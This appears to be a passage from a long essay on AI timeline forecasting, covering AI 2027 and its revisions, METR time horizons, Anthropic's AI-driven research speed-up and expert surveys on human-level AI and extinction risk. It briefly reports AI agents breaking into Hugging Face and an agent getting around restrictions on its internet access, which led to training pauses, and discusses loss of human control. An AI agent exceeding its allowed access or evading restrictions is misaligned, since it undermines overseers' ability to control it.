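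The story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By the time it came out, he had moved his median to 2028, and Scott Alexander, a co-author, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The other authors mostly had later medians, although 2027 or 2028 was close to the most likely year for most of them. A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an even chance that the event comes after 2029.

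Newspapers mostly ignored this distinction. When the authors published a new forecasting model around the start of 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) announced that the expert behind a grim prediction had changed his mind, and tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* asked whether the AI apocalypse was postponed. Both followed an article in *The Guardian* and reported that the authors now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. HotNews.ro also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called the scenario a work of fiction, and noted that US Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it in an interview.

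Kokotajlo replied that the authors' dates had been later than 2027 from the start and had since moved a little later. He and two colleagues described a series of gradual changes in a correction that Longterm Wiki summarises. They also set their model's website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default instead of Lifland's, to reduce confusion. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at the time was late 2029, somewhat earlier than the date in the newspapers.

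### The authors' own marks

The story contains many figures for 2025 that can be checked against what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at roughly 65% of the story's pace. The group raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

At 65% of the story's pace, an event set 23 months after publication would take about 35 months. The system that programs better than any person would then arrive in March 2028 instead of March 2027, and the one that does better research around the start of 2029. At 75%, the dates would be about November 2027 and July 2028. These dates assume that the percentage stays constant. But in the story, AI speeds up its own development, so even a short early delay could postpone the fastest growth.

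The average also combines very different results. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story, while the grade for how much AI speeds up research was 17%. One of the forecasters explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this grade was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because growth since then was slow. The 65% therefore depends partly on how much weight each prediction gets, and on judgements about the past that the forecasters can revise.

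### How METR measures a time horizon

Short forecasts of the past two years have relied heavily on time horizons, which METR introduced in 2025 to solve a problem with AI tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a test, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. METR puts all its tasks on one scale by recording how long each one takes people.

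1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming. One set consists of 66 small steps from a developer's work that last between 1 and 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. People with the right skills do the tasks while METR times them.
3. An AI model tries the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The chance falls as the tasks get longer.
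5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With *t* for the time a person needs, *h* for the 50% horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, one can write it as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half. In February 2026, METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only 63 minutes at 80%. These two points give a slope *b* of about 0.53, which is quite flat. On that curve, the model has about a 22% chance of completing a task that takes a person a 167-hour working month, but it reaches 95% reliability only on tasks of about three minutes. Both figures are rough, because they fall outside the range METR tested precisely. But they show why an employer can't count on a model with a 14.5-hour horizon to finish two days' work.

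The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works. The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

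METR corrected its method in March 2026. This lowered recent values by up to 20% and explains the drop from 14.5 hours to about 12. The earlier rows come from its January table and do not include the correction. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, reached "at least" 16 hours.

### From twelve hours to a month

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The new version gave a doubling time of about 196 days for models released since 2019, but 89 days for those released since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic were all about four months. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, eightfold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days.

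A 12-hour horizon must double about 3.8 times to reach a 167-hour working month, while the 80% horizon of 63 minutes must double about 7.3 times.

| Doubling time | A month's work at 50% success | A month's work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 25 months, March 2028 | 47 months, January 2030 |
| 4 months | 15 months, May 2027 | 29 months, July 2028 |
| 89 days | 11 months, January 2027 | 21 months, November 2027 |

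The dates are counted from February 2026, assuming that both horizons double equally fast. The choice of doubling time moves the 50% date by 14 months, and the stricter standard adds another 10 to 22 months.

Nobody knows which doubling time will hold. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently trained their models much more with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could multiply this training quickly when it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share.

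METR can't easily tell whether the trend continues, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The working month in the table is about ten times as long. To measure a horizon of that length, METR would need many tasks that take weeks, and would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

The kind of task matters even more than the doubling time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on large, easy-to-check programming tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies. By that estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of four to six hours on the internal tasks and about 240 hours, more than a working month, on the easy-to-check ones.

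Mathematics is especially easy to check. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in a form that a computer can verify line by line. A bank's decision to lend to a bakery is much harder to check. The bank may need five years to find out whether the loan was a good decision, and it never finds out what would have happened to the applicants it refused. Loan officers also have to answer for their choices to managers and courts. METR's tasks include nothing like this, so a longer time horizon is only weak evidence that a machine can decide as well as an institution does.

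Such a machine could still affect who makes decisions. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that month-long horizons might speed up AI research and make human control harder. According to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, she also said that even with obedient machines, one person or organisation could seize power more easily if an army needs almost no people.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

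The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

One reason was that the group had cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If, for illustration, an automated coder were ten doublings away, that change alone would bring it forward by 10 to 15 months.

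In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They preferred uplift. Their method subtracts 1 from uplift to get the gain, then projects the gain forward using its doubling time. For example, engineers who work 1.5 times as fast have a gain of 0.5. After three doublings the gain is 4, and they work five times as fast. Somebody still has to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide, which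 is a problem similar to the one the old method had. The authors' dates became only slightly earlier, but the authors felt somewhat more confident in them.

### How much AI research AI does

In *AI 2027*, everything after the first steps depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is the premise of Good's intelligence explosion. Laboratories have started to measure AI's role in this research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

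The result of extending these figures depends on the curve used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is often how a technology spreads, reaches 95% around March 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's more detailed data and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

A high share of research would also not prove that progress had become faster. In February 2026, Joel Becker of METR thought AI was probably speeding up the people who build it but could not yet improve itself. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* adds that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend. Some months later, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was one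 model, and Anthropic might have achieved the jump with an increase in computing power that it could not repeat.

In its August public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally correct, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

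### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, a small team studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

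The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company was making about two years' progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, which answers Todd's main doubt. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

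Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were accurate, the company's overall productivity might only have doubled. For example, if half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

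There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution:

- **The method:** Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.
- **The tasks:** the index covers work that is easy to verify, on which AI systems do best.
- **The starting point:** progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and this would make the later rate look faster by comparison.
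- **The missing evidence:** Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it may have had a reason to look fast. But two months earlier it had publicly given a lower figure than METR's, and METR does not accept payment from the companies it studies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

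Evidence from released models looks less dramatic. The best score on Epoch's own index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since 2024. The writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and pointed out that OpenAI's models had made little progress on the company's real research tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that much of the acceleration METR found appears only when models that Anthropic had not released are included. Released models may therefore lag the acceleration by a few months, in which case Naam's evidence will soon look different. If they still show no acceleration by the middle of 2027, his case will be much stronger.

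METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it changed its opinion several times during the study and was not confident in the result. Good's argument holds only if each gain makes the next at least as easy, and one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow.

People still ran the research. Employees told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting them and little from fully autonomous work, although there were signs that this would soon change. Their account is slightly at odds with the 26% of work that Claude "leads", and suggests that this work still involves a good deal of human help.

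In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

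### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward sharply. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

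They started from the premise that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. One can get this figure from METR's estimates by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. They calculated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. At the start of the year, real progress had seemed to be about a third slower than the scenario's. The 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from more computing power, so it isn't comparable with OpenBrain's 50%, which covers only algorithmic progress.

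They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
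| Use their full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from a single company, and most assume that its acceleration is real. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates agreed for a similar reason.

The February date in the last row has another weakness, because it depends on a model that may be wrong. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. When something so unlikely seems to happen, the model itself is in doubt, and the authors listed several ways it might be wrong. The February date comes from the few runs that matched that speed-up. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

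METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall pace were 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that gain, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected for the year. Forecasters would then have much less reason to move any dates.

A superhuman AI researcher would be a capability. Its definition mentions dismissing people, but a company that had one could still keep its human researchers. The November forecast is therefore about the third step of *AI 2027*, and it could be right about 2027 even if the committee never makes the wrong choice.

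*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a critic of the original story, also gives a date. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". If METR is right, there is already some evidence against the second prediction, but people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

### Forecasts at full speed and the pauses of 2026

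The November forecast applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is a forecast of how fast the companies could go. To predict what will happen, one also needs to estimate the chance that they slow down.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at full speed and a 20% chance with a substantial slowdown, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. (The numbers are invented.) The overall chance is then:

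0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

An event that is likely at full speed is now slightly less likely than not, although nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

A slowdown became much more realistic in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused part of its training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

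These decisions show that people could still stop the machines, which the committee in the race ending of *AI 2027* chose not to do. They also show that a company may accept some delay even while its rivals keep working, contrary to what Vinge expected. But the delays were short. thezvi reported that by late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time Amodei made his appeal.

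Pauses of a few weeks make little difference to a forecast if the pace has really doubled. A company would have to stop for half of every year to return to its old average. A slowdown long enough to move the date from 2027 into the 2030s would probably need an agreement between companies and between countries, with a way to check compliance. In November OpenAI suggested one possible measure, how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and called on other companies to publish the same figures.

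Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown. They urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think the companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A warning can help to prevent what it predicts, as Brown and Duguid told Joy in 2000. If people take this advice, the forecast's condition will not be met and nobody will be able to score it. Lifland and colleagues could then say they were right about the danger, while their critics could say there had never been any. It would therefore help to agree now on what the measurements should show by mid-2027 if development continues at full speed.

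## What expert surveys say and whether the date keeps receding

The AI Futures Project's dates of 2027 come from a few people who specialise in such forecasts. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of researchers, and the largest surveys give much later dates.

### The 1972 survey

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is the 1972 one that casts doubt on the "15 years" in Darrach's article. In it, 67 computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported their answers.

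| Expected wait | Share of answers | Years this covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The largest group was right, since no computer had adult human intelligence by 2022. Most of the others were too optimistic by decades. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics of the period may have had less reason to publish their views. If so, the famous forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

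Nobody seems to have asked the 67 respondents how confident they were, so someone who answered "more than 50 years" might still have thought there was a 30% chance of a much shorter wait. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

### What the current surveys ask

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less of their work.

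AI Impacts asked respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The average of their probabilities for each year reaches 50% in 2042. This average hides a lot of disagreement. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the average reached 10% in 2027 but 50% only in 2047.

Other groups have asked about different events:

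| Survey | Who answered | What has to happen | Date or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A panel of experts | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 volunteers | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a school exam | August 2028 |
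| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | AI passes harder tests, one of which involves assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The date from Cybernews, a technology publication, is the median answer.

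The condition in the second row is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such AI exists at 80%, and then gave 2050 as the median year if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents this round of the survey. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly:

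0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On these figures, the experts think it slightly more likely than not that human-level AI won't exist by 2050, so a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2050" would be wrong. This reading is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and their median on the same condition was 2047.

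The dates differ partly because some of the events are much harder to achieve than others. A machine that passes a school exam and a conversation test may be unable to run a nursery. AI Impacts also collected its answers before most of the recent progress, so the same researchers might give an earlier date now.

Researchers disagree even when they have read the same definition and can try the same systems. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers thought that AI matching a well-trained person already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

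In the same survey, 52.4% said this level of AI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, at least 18% must hold both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough by 2031. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are especially bad at predicting breakthroughs. A breakthrough can come sooner than expected as well as later.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

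AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, specifically when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It calls this full automation of labour. The dates respondents give are decades later than those given for tasks.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
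| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This makes little sense if one takes the definitions literally. A loan officer's job consists of tasks such as reading applications, estimating risks and explaining refusals. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of the loan officer's tasks and those of every other occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than the first date.

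AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anybody would adopt it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. If respondents followed these instructions, the 56-year gap does not reflect how long employers, customers and courts would take to accept machines.

Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap between the answers to the two questions is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording contribute. AI Impacts says the two questions have always received very different answers. In its 2023 survey, only 774 of the 2,778 participants answered the question about occupations, so the gap is mostly between different groups of people and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

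A likely explanation is that people find "every task" abstract, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and judges. Picturing these jobs may remind them of difficulties they would otherwise miss. It may also make it hard to ignore whether machines would actually be adopted. For example, a judge has the authority to send someone to prison, and many people would say a machine cannot have that authority however well it reasons.

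The gap between 2042 and 2098 shows how much the wording matters, since people can use the same survey to argue that machines will soon do all our work or that they won't. Neither date is a forecast of when machines will displace human decision-makers. Robodebt replaced officials' decisions with a machine's long before machines could do every task, and countries might keep human judges long after machines can.

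### What researchers say about losing control

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 survey the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

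One version of the question is about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome. In 2023 its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. A consistent person could not give the first a higher probability, because any case in which loss of control over AI causes the outcome is also a case in which AI advances cause it.

Different people answered the two versions, so again no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were large, and the difference resembles a well-known effect in psychology, in which people find an outcome more likely when someone describes how it could happen. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave about a one-in-ten chance or more.

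Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for framing the question this way. Researchers bring up the subject less often when nobody suggests it to them. According to Portfolio, only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in one study named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Both results can be right, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about a more likely problem. In the 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

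The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and leaves respondents to decide what counts as severe. A researcher who expects most banks, hospitals and ministries to become unable to work without AI might answer 90% if he considers that severe disempowerment and 2% if he doesn't. The 10% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely people are to lose the ability to take back control of decisions, even if researchers are good judges of such risks.

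A smaller survey, by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, asked more explicitly about control. Its question to 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries was how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, a Swedish university, said 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

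Respondents may also repeat the results of earlier surveys, which are well known in the field. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their 10% matches the researchers' median from 2024, but Kauk warns that the models probably repeat their training data, including published surveys of experts. Researchers who have read that their colleagues say 10% may do something similar.

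### How Armstrong and Sotala counted

The charge that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away rests mainly on the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. To compare them, Armstrong had to turn each one into a single year:

- If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint.
- If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year.
- If a prediction came from a group of experts, he used the median expert's date.
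- If a forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules are reasonable, but they can distort a prediction. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years" and required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The midpoint of his range is 252 years, but he plainly meant he did not know. Under the third rule, the predictions of the 67 computer scientists of 1972 count as one, the same as a single magazine writer's.

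Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that new forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

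### The 2016 correction and what survived it

Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, only one for how each forecaster had reached his date. In that column, 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", which seems to have meant that they relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had compared predictions that gave no reasons with a mixture of all the rest, and they agreed that this was a mistake.

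Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. The supposed group of experts included Darrach, a journalist, while the other included several AI researchers. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in 2014, so it stood for about four years.

After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecasters' professions.

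| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster was weaker but still present. Every group except "everyone else" chose 10 to 25 years more often than other ranges of similar length. The groups differed a great deal, however. People working on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to say more than 75 years as 10 to 25. Each group was small, so a few more predictions could change its percentages noticeably.

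Even in the whole collection, nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range, so "always" is a considerable exaggeration. The wide disagreement between forecasters also remained after the correction, and it may be the more important result. If one researcher expects human-level AI in 15 years and another in 80, at least one of them is badly wrong, whatever the average is.

### Three groups of forecasters

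The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of it and found that about 70% came from three groups:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of whom belonged to the same mailing lists.
- 23 came from people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, questioned in 2011 and 2012.

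He put another 29 forecasts in a fourth category, which would bring the total to 75, not 65, so one of his numbers must be wrong. The three groups supplied most of the forecasts under either total, 71% of 65 or 61% of 75.

The futurists read and argued with each other, so their 18 similar dates are much less informative than 18 independent ones would be. Muehlhauser also points out that the people who assembled the original collection worked with MIRI, which had close ties to this group. Collectors with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

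The collection also has a long gap from 1971 to 1992, for which the searchers found only three individual forecasts of something like human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations of computing power. The predictions of the 1960s had embarrassed researchers, and the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. In 1984 a panel of senior researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". If researchers had always been predicting human-level machines within 20 years, there would be more such forecasts from these two decades.

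### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. He named this the Maes-Garreau law, after two people who had noticed it. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

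That is little more than one might expect by chance. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of the expected death, about 17% would have fallen that close. The result counts against Kelly's law, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking. A forecaster of 40 who hopes AI will cure his diseases would presumably want it well before he turns 80, so he might favor a date 20 years away.

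The usual explanation for the 15-to-25-year cluster is that a date 20 years away makes the forecaster's work seem important, but he will probably have retired before anyone can show that he was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala describe this explanation without testing it. The explanation fits an older professor better than Minsky, who was 33 when he first said that machines might surpass people within his lifetime.

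### Whether the date is still receding

If the date really receded, it would move one year later every year. The AI Impacts surveys show the opposite.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a date of 2042, whereas the 45-year wait forecast in 2016 would have put it at 2069. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all the questions stayed the same, so a change of wording doesn't explain the difference. A change of respondents might explain part of it, since the 2022 survey covered about 700 researchers from two conferences and the 2023 survey drew on six sources. But the sources were the same in 2023 and 2024, and the date still moved five years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022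 and 2023 surveys is a more obvious reason for the largest change.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. It treats none of the groups as especially reliable. Some individuals have kept the same date. Kurzweil, for example, has said 2029 since 1999, so his date was 30 years away then and is three years away now.

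A sceptic could still point out that the latest AI Impacts date is 18 years ahead and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is 24 years ahead, both within the 15-to-30-year range. Researchers' forecasts were outside that range in 2016 and 2022, and entered it only in 2023. The next few surveys will help to show whether the date is receding. If researchers surveyed in 2030 say 2042 or earlier, the date will be less than 15 years away. If they say 2048, it will have started to recede.

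### How much the old failures should count

A forecaster can repeat "20 years" for decades without being foolish or dishonest. Suppose she thinks that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and that this chance stays the same. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The chance that it arrives within *t* years is:

P = 1 − 0.966ᵗ

This probability reaches one half when *t* is 20. After each year without human-level AI, she makes the same calculation, so her median is always 20 years away.

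She should start to doubt the 3.4% annual chance, though. If it were right, the chance of going 60 years without human-level AI would be only 13%, compared with 55% if the true chance were 1% a year. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1960 should therefore have favoured the lower one by about four to one in 2020. At 1% a year, the median wait is 69 years.

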